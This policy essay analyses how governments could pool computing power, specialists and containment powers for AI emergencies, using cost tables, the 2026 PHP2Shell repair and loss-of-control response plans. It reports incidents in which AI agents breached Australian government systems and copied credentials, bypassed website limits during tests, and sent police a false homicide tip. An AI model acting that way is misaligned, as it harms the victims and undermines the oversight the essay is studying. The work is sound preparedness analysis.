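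Governments own large supercomputers, and the Federation of American Scientists proposes using the Energy Department's for less sensitive tests. But governments cannot run a company's model on these machines unless the company provides the weights. Examiners could instead work inside the company's data centre, which would lower the risk of theft but let the company watch the investigation. The Federation also warns that no existing data centre is secure enough to keep out the most determined states. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, still list secure infrastructure for testing models among the problems to work on.

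Raters in the study by Mengesha and colleagues judged that measures involving private AI infrastructure would be the hardest for governments to improvise. The study recommends checking before a crisis which relationships with developers, suppliers and allied regulators would work during one.

In one workable arrangement, each government would sign contracts with companies on its territory, and governments would promise one another to use those contracts when a partner asked for help. The promise between governments is necessary because a company's government could still interfere, as with the WHO's vaccine contracts. In June 2026 the American government ordered Anthropic, under export controls, to suspend all access to two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Access returned on 1 July. A foreign agency that had planned to use those models in an emergency would have been without them for weeks.

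### What 10,000 chips would cost

Suppose that responders want 10,000 chips of the H100 type, which Nvidia introduced in 2022 and many companies still rent out. At an illustrative $2 an hour, keeping them idle all year would cost

$$10{,}000 \times \$2 \times 8{,}760 \text{ hours} \approx \$175 \text{ million}$$

Under a call-on right, using them for 14 days would cost

$$10{,}000 \times \$2 \times 336 \text{ hours} \approx \$6.7 \text{ million}$$

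plus a fee for the right itself. A yearly fee of 10 percent of the rental value would add $17.5 million. The total, about $24 million in a year with one 14-day emergency, would still be only a seventh of the cost of idle chips.

Two dollars an hour is near the bottom of the current range. *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (IntuitionLabs, 2025, updated October 2026) lists prices from $1.49 to $6.98 an hour. *H100 Rental Price in September 2026* (Narahari, 2026) cites a market median of about $3.39. For the newest generation of chips, *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı) gives a median of $5.45 in November. Amazon's cloud service also sells prepaid reservations, called "Capacity Blocks", at $5.97 an hour for each H100.

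| Price per chip-hour | What it represents | 10,000 chips idle for a year | 10,000 chips used for 14 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | Illustrative price | $175 million | $6.7 million |
| $3.39 | H100 median | $297 million | $11.4 million |
| $5.45 | Median for the newest chips | $477 million | $18.3 million |
| $5.97 | Amazon's prepaid H100 blocks | $523 million | $20.1 million |

The call-on right is cheaper than idle chips at every price, but it would be a mistake to use it for everything. Keeping 512 chips idle at $2 an hour each would cost about $9 million a year, which a government could afford for examining dangerous models. It would want those chips in its own secure building anyway. The building and its staff would cost far more than the chips. The Federation estimates that the whole centre would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up and $67 million to $155 million a year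 to run.

### What the owner gives up

The rental price understates what some owners would lose. If a cloud company takes chips from its customers, it may have to compensate them and could lose their business. An AI developer training a new model uses thousands of chips on one calculation, and removing some of them can stop the rest.

Meta trained one of its Llama models on 16,000 H100s. If 10,000 of them were diverted to an emergency for 14 days and the other 6,000 stood idle, the idle chips would add about $4 million to the $6.7 million cost of the diverted ones, at $2 per chip per hour. The owner would also lose any work since the last saved copy of the model, and two weeks against its competitors. That delay may be the most expensive part. An owner with 200,000 chips could provide the same 10,000 by giving up 5 percent of its capacity, probably by postponing some experiments.

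Owners should therefore be free to choose which chips to hand over, as long as the chips meet the agreed standard. A few hours' notice would let them save their work and move customers to other machines. Spreading a search for software flaws among several companies would also keep each company's contribution small.

Prices can also move sharply between the promise and the call. In spring 2026, rental capacity was short and H100 prices rose by 40 percent, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. The price of Nvidia's newer B200 rose faster, from $2.31 to $4.95 an hour in six weeks, as Tunguz reports. If a company had promised 10,000 B200s at the old price, honouring a 14-day call after the rise would have cost it almost $9 million in lost rent. A penalty for refusing would have to exceed that to have much effect. The contract could instead tie the price to a published index, which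 would protect the owner but leave the public buyer with an uncertain bill.

### Repairing PHP in October 2026

PHP may run as many as 70 percent of the world's websites. The non-profit foundation behind it has 14 mostly part-time contractors and one full-time employee, its director, Elizabeth Barron, according to The Straits Times' *PHP Foundation ‘under-funded’ with only 1 full-time staff member, director says*.

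In August 2026, researchers at the security companies Calif and Wiz, working independently and with the help of AI models, found two flaws in PHP that could let an outsider take over a web server. Maintainers had known about the underlying weakness since 2024. Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* reports that they did not at first consider it alarming and went back and forth over how to fix it without breaking other people's extensions. Root.cz's *PHP chce vylepšit bezpečnostní politiku a nasadí více odborníků, auditorů i nástrojů* adds that the team was short of people and needed unanimous agreement. The PHP Foundation now plans to let a majority decide.

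The flaws were ordinary programming mistakes, so the case is a borderline AI incident. But responders would have to do the same kind of repair work if attackers used AI to find such flaws first.

The maintainers planned to release the fix on 22 October and shared it confidentially with companies that distribute PHP, so that everyone could update at once. Fastly's *PHP2Shell*, which draws partly on the foundation's account, shows how that plan failed.

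| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 20 October, about 15:00 | The flaws' reference numbers begin to spread online |
| 19:30 | PHP moves the release forward by a day |
| About 20:00 | Calif mistakenly publishes a video of its working attack |
| 21 October, 03:59 | Fastly detects the first scanning tool named after the flaws |
| 07:41 | The security company Chainguard publishes software containing the repair |
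| 14:00 | PHP releases the official repair |

The maintainers had 23 hours between the leak and the release. Outside help that needed two days to get ready, which is quick for any military force, would have come too late. But Calif had reported the first flaw on 1 August, 81 days before the release. Extra specialists would have been much more useful then, when there was still time to design and test a repair quietly.

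Money committed beforehand did help. According to Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding*, the foundation said that without its funding, several people could not have worked on the problem full time, "eventually through weekends and around the clock". The foundation had an interest in saying so, since it was also appealing for more money, but the claim is easy to believe of such a small organisation.

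After the release, companies that host websites had to install the repair, but nearly 73 percent of PHP installations were running versions that the project no longer supported. OVHcloud's *php2shell* says the French host's engineers wrote their own repairs for eight old versions and installed them across 5,000 servers. The Czech host Webglobe updated the supported versions on its 1,200 servers in about three hours. Lupa.cz's *PHP2Shell očima CTO Webglobe* reports that the oldest versions, for which Webglobe's staff also wrote repairs, took the whole next day. For versions in between, Webglobe used packages prepared by one developer, Ondřej Surý, but the servers distributing them were overloaded. A shared team could have written the repairs for old versions once for all hosts, and a commitment of extra download capacity might have been more useful that evening than thousands of AI chips.

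The damage was limited. London's Metropolitan Police and some Dutch government services took websites offline as a precaution, but by mid-November only a handful of break-ins had been confirmed, according to ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders*. The flaws were hard to exploit reliably, so the case shows where the repair effort was short of resources but not how it would have coped with a successful mass attack.

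### Finding and releasing specialists

Specialists are less interchangeable than H100 chips, since someone who maintains PHP may be of little use in examining an AI model. Even one national testing centre of the kind the Federation envisions would need 80 to 150 technical staff, and it would have to use special hiring rules and better pay to recruit them from private companies. At the PHP project, the number of proposed changes has nearly doubled in a year, but the number of contributors has not.

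Emergencies also require many people. Staffing one post day and night takes 168 hours of work a week, or just over four people working ordinary hours, so 50 specialists could fill about 12 posts. If each specialist cost $2,000 a day and worked ten days in a fortnight, the bill for all 50 would be $1 million for that fortnight, much less than the bill for the chips. The main difficulty is getting the specialists released from their usual jobs.

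Dusch's case is a small precedent. According to PHP Foundation (2026), a grant in May 2026 paid for him to spend six months on PHP security, and his employer, which makes PHP monitoring tools, let him take the time off. In the first month, his team and its volunteers scanned more than 300 software packages and contributed to nearly 100 fixes, but he had hardly any time for PHP itself. A company is less likely to release a specialist during an emergency. On 21 October, OVHcloud and Webglobe needed their best PHP engineers for their own servers, just as every European hospital needed its own masks in 2020. A reserve should therefore include people whose employers do not depend on the same software, though they may be hard to find for software as common as PHP.

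Security clearance further limits which specialists can help. Some tests of AI models involve secrets about nuclear weapons, and a government can take months to clear someone to see them. Many good researchers are foreign citizens who may not qualify. Governments could clear a small group before an incident and keep the secret parts of an investigation separate, so that everyone else could help with the rest.

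The hardest conflict of interest occurs when the incident is at a specialist's own employer. The company's engineers know the model best, and an investigation without them would be slow. But they may own shares in the company or have approved the design that failed, which would give them a reason to play down the incident. A rival's engineers would have a reason to exaggerate it and might learn trade secrets. The company's staff could reasonably operate the systems and answer questions, while outsiders with no stake in the company or its competitors judge how serious the incident was and report to the government.

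Specialists also need protection from lawsuits. A hurried repair can take down a hospital's website, and few volunteers would want to help if they might have to defend the repair in court. Five days after the PHP release, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler was already advising organisations in *PHP2Shell* (2026) to keep their records from 1 August onwards and to consider what their suppliers were responsible for.

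The work continues after the repair. Infosecurity Magazine's *Patching PHP2Shell Was the Easy Part* describes an attacker who entered an American government-affiliated network through its firewall and took a stored password. Thieves may wait weeks before using a stolen password, so some specialists would have to stay longer than the 14 days in the cost example.

### Draft terms

The main terms could look like this. "Precedent" means a similar term exists elsewhere, though it may not have worked in a large emergency. "Inference" means the term follows from the cases but has no close model.

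| Term | Computing power and models | Specialists | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | A fixed number of chip-hours, and use of the company's strongest model with fewer restrictions | A number of people for each skill, with substitutes | Precedent: Glasswing's free use. Inference: the rest |
| Readiness | Model access in 4 hours, chips in 24 | First people online in 12 hours, the rest in 48 | Inference from the PHP timetable |
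| Trigger | An agency's decision on a request, which may be secret | The same | Precedent: the EU Cybersecurity Reserve. Inference: use before a flaw is public |
| Payment | A yearly fee, and an agreed price or index for use | A yearly fee to the employer, and a daily rate | Precedent: prepaid cloud capacity and EU response contracts. Inference: the price index |
| Recall clause | Only for an emergency in the owner's own systems, with notice | The same, with a substitute if possible | Precedent: the EU's disaster pool. Inference: notice and substitutes |
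| Confidentiality | Written limits on every message, and one release time | The same, with exclusion for a breach | Precedent: the Traffic Light Protocol. Inference: the penalty |
| Exercises | A real job moved to the promised chips every year | A rehearsal using an old flaw | Precedent: yearly exercises in the American blueprint. Inference: moving a real job |
| Liability | The public buyer covers honest mistakes | The same | Precedent: the nuclear assistance convention, in part |
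| Conflicts of interest | Outsiders observe tests at the owner's site | The employer's staff advise, outsiders judge | Inference |

The biggest departure from existing reserves is allowing the reserve to be activated in secret before any harm occurs. Companies might fear endless calls on their computing power and specialists, since AI now finds thousands of serious software flaws. The agreement could limit early calls to software that many essential services depend on, and cap the days of use per year. The agency would also need to act when a software maintainer asks for help, without waiting for an attack on a government.

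Confidentiality may be the hardest term to keep. The Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels showing who may see information, has no legal force, according to Akamai's *TLP Is Not a Suggestion*. It also fails if the information is passed on without its label. According to Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic*, a consultant who helped spread the PHP news had been told there was no embargo by a contact, who had heard it from someone else.

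As a distributor, Chainguard had the repair in advance, according to Mynavi News' *PHPの重大脆弱性、情報流出と修正版の先行公開で混乱* (2026). Its chief executive defended the early release, saying he had consulted several researchers and told the group at once. The secret was already leaking by then. But attackers can compare repaired software with the old version to work out what was wrong, so a company that protects its own customers early may expose everyone else's. Fastly's *CVEs and Good Corporate Citizenship* makes this argument, though Fastly competes with some of the companies that moved first. TechRadar's *AWS says hackers tried to exploit PHP security issues days before fix* reports that Amazon later found an attempted attack from 17 October, before any of the public leaks, so somebody outside the group may already have known.

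Each additional contributor who knows about a flaw makes a leak more likely. If 100 organisations each independently have a 99 percent chance of keeping a secret, the chance that none leaks it is only about 37 percent. An agreement can still have many contributors of chips, because a company can supply them without knowing which flaw they are being used to find. Only a much smaller group of specialists should receive the details until the repair is ready.

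## Committing the means to contain an AI system

The PHP maintainers could stop attacks by repairing the software the attackers were targeting. If the harm comes from an AI system that is still running, somebody also has to stop the system itself. Most ways to do this are routine for companies, which suspend customers, disconnect machines and cancel passwords every day. But in an emergency, the people who can do these things may work for a different company and in a different country from the people being harmed.

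| Measure | Who can take it | Legal basis | Speed | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the service | The developer, perhaps on a government's order | The developer's own terms, export controls, the EU AI Act | Hours | Every customer loses the model |
| Cut off rented computers | The cloud company | Its contract with the customer, or an official order | Minutes to hours | The customer's other work stops too |
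| Isolate a network | Its owner, an internet provider or a government | Ownership, telecoms law, emergency powers | Minutes for one organisation, much longer for a country | Hospitals, payments and telephones may fail |
| Revoke credentials (passwords and digital keys) | Whoever issued them | The issuer's own security rules | Minutes | Legitimate users are locked out |
| Restore affected systems | The victim and its suppliers | The victim's own authority | Days to weeks | Services stay down and recent data may be lost |

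The speeds are rough estimates, and they assume that somebody already knows what to shut off.

The legal powers to contain an AI system are patchy. The EU AI Act allows the European Commission to make a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. The United States has no law written for that purpose. A 1934 law lets the president close wire communications after proclaiming a state or threat of war, but how far that power covers the internet is unsettled. Cloud companies' standard contracts usually let them suspend a customer whose use threatens security, though a company may hesitate if the customer is large and the complaint comes from a foreign agency.

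Stopping a model also doesn't undo what it has done. In June 2026 an experimental OpenAI model got into the Australian government's Medicare statistics service, where it copied credentials and internal files and wrote files of its own, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). OpenAI could switch off its model, but only the people who ran the service could cancel those credentials and check those files.

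### Weights that anyone can download

None of this works well once a developer has published a model's weights. Anyone who has downloaded them can run the model on their own machines, without an account that the developer could close. Somani and colleagues add that people can modify such models with little oversight, so the developer may not know what versions exist.

A government can order a website to remove a published model's weights, which stops new downloads from that site, but it cannot find every existing copy. If 10,000 people had downloaded the weights and 99.9 percent obeyed a request to delete them, about ten copies would remain, and one is enough to make more. Governments could still restrict the large computers needed to run the biggest models, and owners could fix weaknesses in the systems most likely to be attacked. But an agreement should not include a promise to "withdraw"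 a published model, because nobody can keep it.

### A plan for response and recovery

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) contains the fullest plan for using such measures. Gruetzemacher considers only catastrophic losses of control, in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. No response can help in the impossible cases, so he recommends that governments prevent them by strengthening security, for instance by ensuring that power stations have a physical off-switch that nobody can bypass by computer.

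For the others, he separates accidents from adversarial incidents, in which a system works against the people trying to stop it. In an accident, for example, several AI systems might react to one another faster than anyone can supervise. Automatic circuit-breakers suit accidents because breaking the connection ends the problem and operators can reset quickly. In an adversarial incident, officials would authorise increasingly severe steps and keep each in place until they had verified that it worked.

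Both kinds of response have three levels. Class 0 measures affect at most one facility. Class 1 measures affect whole cloud regions, computing clusters or networks. Class 2 measures shut down power or industrial production, which could endanger billions of people by interrupting food, water and medical supplies. Gruetzemacher would reserve Class 2 measures for an imminent loss of human control over the future.

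The step after containment is what he calls threat neutralisation. If operators reconnect everything while the harmful system still exists, they undo the containment. He suggests restarting machines in a restricted "safe mode" for checks, and notes that the surest and most expensive course is to leave some infrastructure off permanently and replace it. Recovery then means restoring government, networks, finance and supply chains without closing off later choices or concentrating power. Stocks of food and medicine also matter because leaders who know that the public can survive a shutdown are more likely to order one in time.

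His rule for moving up a class is less convincing. He would set the threshold at roughly the damage that the containment measure would cause. If officials count only damage that has already happened, they will act late, as happened with the pandemic bonds. They should compare the damage a shutdown would cause with the further harm it is likely to prevent.

Gruetzemacher explicitly leaves out detection and verification. He expects that no country could manage a widely spread incident without either cooperating with other countries or violating their sovereignty. He calls international coordination essential but does not discuss how to achieve it. Two events in 2026 give some idea of what governments and companies can do at the lower end of his scale.

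### The order of 12 June 2026

At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department barring it from giving any foreign national access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, even inside the United States. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic cut off everyone because it could not separate foreigners from Americans at short notice. Kahn (2026) had reported the shutdown by 12:25 the next morning, so the shutdown took at most about seven hours.

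Turning the models back on took far longer. On 26 June the department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to what the company called "a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). Nobody had wanted to cut these users off, but they had been without the model for two weeks. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to strengthen its safeguards and cooperate more closely with the government, according to MeriTalk. Access began to return on 1 July.

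The shutdown was fast partly because it was crude. If the government and Anthropic had kept a list of essential users whose staff had already been checked, they might have exempted those users on the first evening. An agreement on containment should include such a list and a procedure for restarting.

The order also depended on one company running the models and being willing to obey. No model had escaped the company's control. *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Aaj News, 2026) reports that officials feared foreign military intelligence services might misuse the models. The case is therefore good evidence about stopping a service but provides little evidence about catching a system outside its developer's control.

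The department's legal authority for the order was doubtful. Mayer Brown's lawyers point out that the department had treated remote use of software as outside export controls in three published opinions between 2009 and 2014, and that Congress was considering a bill to let it control such use. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* adds that the department often sends companies such private letters about chip exports to China, but had never sent one this broad. The government did not publish the letter.

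Anthropic complied with the directive but disagreed with it. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) described the government's evidence as a verbal account of one narrow way around Fable's safeguards, which had turned up minor flaws that other public models could also find. The company accepted that government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted this done through a transparent process set out in law. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the danger, but its complaint about process would be valid even if the government was right about the risk. Nobody had consulted the foreign customers or their governments.

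### The suspension that October

Anthropic needed nobody's permission to cut off live internet access for its internal evaluations. On 9 October it reported that, during tests and internal use, Claude models had acted on real websites in ways it had not intended. It had already cut access for some high-risk and cybersecurity evaluations, and now extended this to all its internal evaluations, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. The suspension lasts until the company confirms that its safeguards reliably catch such behaviour.

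A developer can presumably disconnect its own tests very quickly, but in one case Anthropic took 72 days to find out that it needed to. On 18 July, a model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*.

Consent was easy because most of the burden fell on Anthropic itself. It had to drop some public evaluations and move others offline, but announced no change to web access in the products it sells. It also decides for itself when the safeguards are good enough. In the company's tests, the safeguards blocked every reported case, which is encouraging, though it already knew about these cases. Other companies made similar choices that autumn. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized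 actions* (2026) describes both Anthropic and OpenAI pausing some training and releases, though neither stopped altogether.

A developer can contain its own system quickly and lawfully if it wants to, and its government can force it to if the developer is within reach. Containment is harder to secure when the victim is abroad and has no power over the developer or the machines running the system.

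### One request, three countries

Suppose a developer in country A rents computers in country B, and one of its AI agents breaks into hospital computer systems in country C. The three governments have promised one another only to keep emergency contacts who answer at night. The hours below are invented and somewhat optimistic.

| Hour | What happens | Who can refuse, and why |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A hospital in C notices the intrusion | The hospital can keep quiet to avoid blame |
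| 1 | C's cyber agency blocks what it can and asks B to stop the computers | C can withhold evidence that contains patient records or intelligence |
| 3 | B's agency examines the request | B can call the evidence weak, or protect a large investor |
| 5 | B asks the data centre to suspend the account | The operator can insist on a court order, because its customer might sue |
| 6 | The operator freezes the computers, and C asks A to have the model stopped everywhere | A can doubt the danger, or lack the legal power |
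| 9 | A asks the developer to stop the model | The developer can offer to stop one agent and spare its other customers |
| 12 | The developer stops the model, and C asks for its records | The developer can claim trade secrets, and A can forbid their export |
| 24 | C asks to send specialists to the data centre | B can refuse them entry, and A can bar them from seeing the model |
| 72 | The developer wants to restart | C can object but cannot prevent it |

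Twelve hours would be fast for officials in three capitals, but software can take many actions in that time. Moise (2026), in *Inteligența artificială a acționat singură timp de patru zile*, reports that OpenAI models took about 17,600 automated actions over roughly four days in July, before and during an intrusion at another company. That is an average of roughly three a minute, or about 2,200 in twelve hours.

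C can do very little alone. It can disconnect its hospitals and change their passwords, which protects the hospitals but does some harm to patients, and the agent can still move on to other victims. B could make the most useful promise, because the data centre's operator can stop the computers without knowing what the model is or why it misbehaved. B could pass a law in advance that lets its agency order a short freeze at a partner's request, and could cover the operator's liability if the request proves mistaken. Freezing the machines instead of wiping them would also preserve the evidence.

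The real Australian case went wrong before the first row of the table, at detection and notification. OpenAI found the June intrusions in mid-August, while reviewing old tests, and told the Australian authorities in September through a general email address. Officials heard of the intrusions almost three months after they happened, according to Smalley and Greig (2026), in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*. A containment agreement can't help a government that doesn't know it has been attacked. The Business Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* reports that Australia has since begun a rapid review of what AI companies must report and whether its laws are adequate. A duty to notify foreign victims, and a staffed address to receive the notices, would cost very little compared with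 anything else in this field.

### Acting at home or admitting outsiders

B could promise C either to shut down the computers itself or to let C's specialists in to help. The first promise is much easier to make because B's own officials would act under B's law, nobody would need a visa, and no foreigner would see inside a data centre that may also hold military or commercial secrets. The shutdown can also be fast, since a telephone call is enough to start it.

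But C has to take B's word for what happened. If the developer were a national champion, or B's intelligence service were using the agent, B might falsely report finding nothing. Even if B were honest, it might lack the skill to tell whether the system had stopped.

Outside responders could check, and could bring skills that B doesn't have. Governments have disliked promising this kind of access since officers quarrelled over bases and passage in 1947, and with AI the responders may also need an export licence. The June order covered even Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, until the letter of 26 June exempted them for Mythos 5. A foreign response team would have needed a licence to use the model it had come to examine. A state that promises to admit responders therefore has to grant the export permission in advance for the promise to be worth much.

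The two could be combined. B would shut down the computers at once, and within a day or two a few named outsiders would inspect the frozen machines and the records under B's supervision. The host also directs the work under the nuclear assistance convention, but there the host has asked for help. Here the victim wants the inspection and B, as host, only has to allow it, so B gains less from agreeing. B would probably want something in return, such as the same right over computers in C. That right would be worth little to B if C has few data centres, as most countries do.

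### Shutting down without asking

Automatic triggers would remove most of these refusals. The governments would agree beforehand that certain events lead to a shutdown, so nobody would have to persuade them during an emergency. Each would accept the rule before knowing whether it would be the victim or the host. Gruetzemacher points to stock exchanges that halt trading in a crash, power grids that disconnect when their frequency moves out of range, and reactors that shut themselves down. He thinks AI circuit-breakers could be built now with little political difficulty, and that they should default to disconnection if the mechanism itself fails.

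His examples measure something simple, like a share price or a frequency, and usually produce an alarm that everyone accepts. An AI monitor would be judging behaviour, and serious incidents are rare. Suppose it checks 100,000 computing jobs a day and wrongly flags only one in 100,000. That makes one false alarm a day. If there is one real incident a year, just one alarm in 366 is genuine. An automatic shutdown is worthwhile only if

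$$pH > C$$

where $p$ is the chance that the alarm is genuine, $H$ the harm that the shutdown would prevent in a genuine case, and $C$ its cost. With $p$ at 1 in 366, pausing one job at a cost of $10,000 makes sense if a real incident would do more than about $3.7 million of damage. Shutting a cloud region at a cost of $100 million makes sense only above about $37 billion. This supports automatic pauses for single jobs or machines, with people deciding on anything larger. Gruetzemacher also considers circuit-breakers generally unsuitable for Class 2, except perhaps where people have already lost the ability to give the order.

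A badly chosen trigger can also stay on permanently. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) found this problem in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* when they applied their escalation criteria to the psychological harm that chatbots cause some people. The harm is continuous and worldwide, so a test for harm across borders is always met. They suggest responding to an abnormal change in the rate of harm instead. They also cite the World Health Organization's rule that a country must report even a single case of smallpox. That rule is a good precedent for automatic warnings, which do little damage when they are wrong, but a weaker one for automatic shutdowns.

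Companies and governments might also use a trigger against rivals. Mayer Brown notes that the June order reportedly followed a warning to officials from another American company. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February, so some people suspected that the government was singling it out. Just Security observes that Commerce could have ended the speculation by publishing its reasons. An automatic rule is fairer in that it applies to every company alike, but somebody who can fake the alarm could shut down a competitor on the day of a product launch. Requiring two independent sources would make that harder, though it would slow the response. Ending a freeze after 24 hours unless an independent panel renewed it would also help, because an accuser would have to produce evidence quickly. In June, the models stayed off until the negotiations ended. The panel would need power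 to extend the freeze at once in a real emergency, so that nobody restarted a dangerous system just because the time limit had expired.

Disagreement over evidence is the hardest objection to answer. A formula can settle disputes about facts that both sides can measure, such as whether a test system connected to the internet when its rules forbade it. But the dispute in June was about how dangerous one bypass was. Anthropic had seen a demonstration of the technique and thought it trivial, while the government thought it serious enough to shut off a model that the company says it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. To automate that decision, Anthropic and the government would first have had to agree on a number for the danger.
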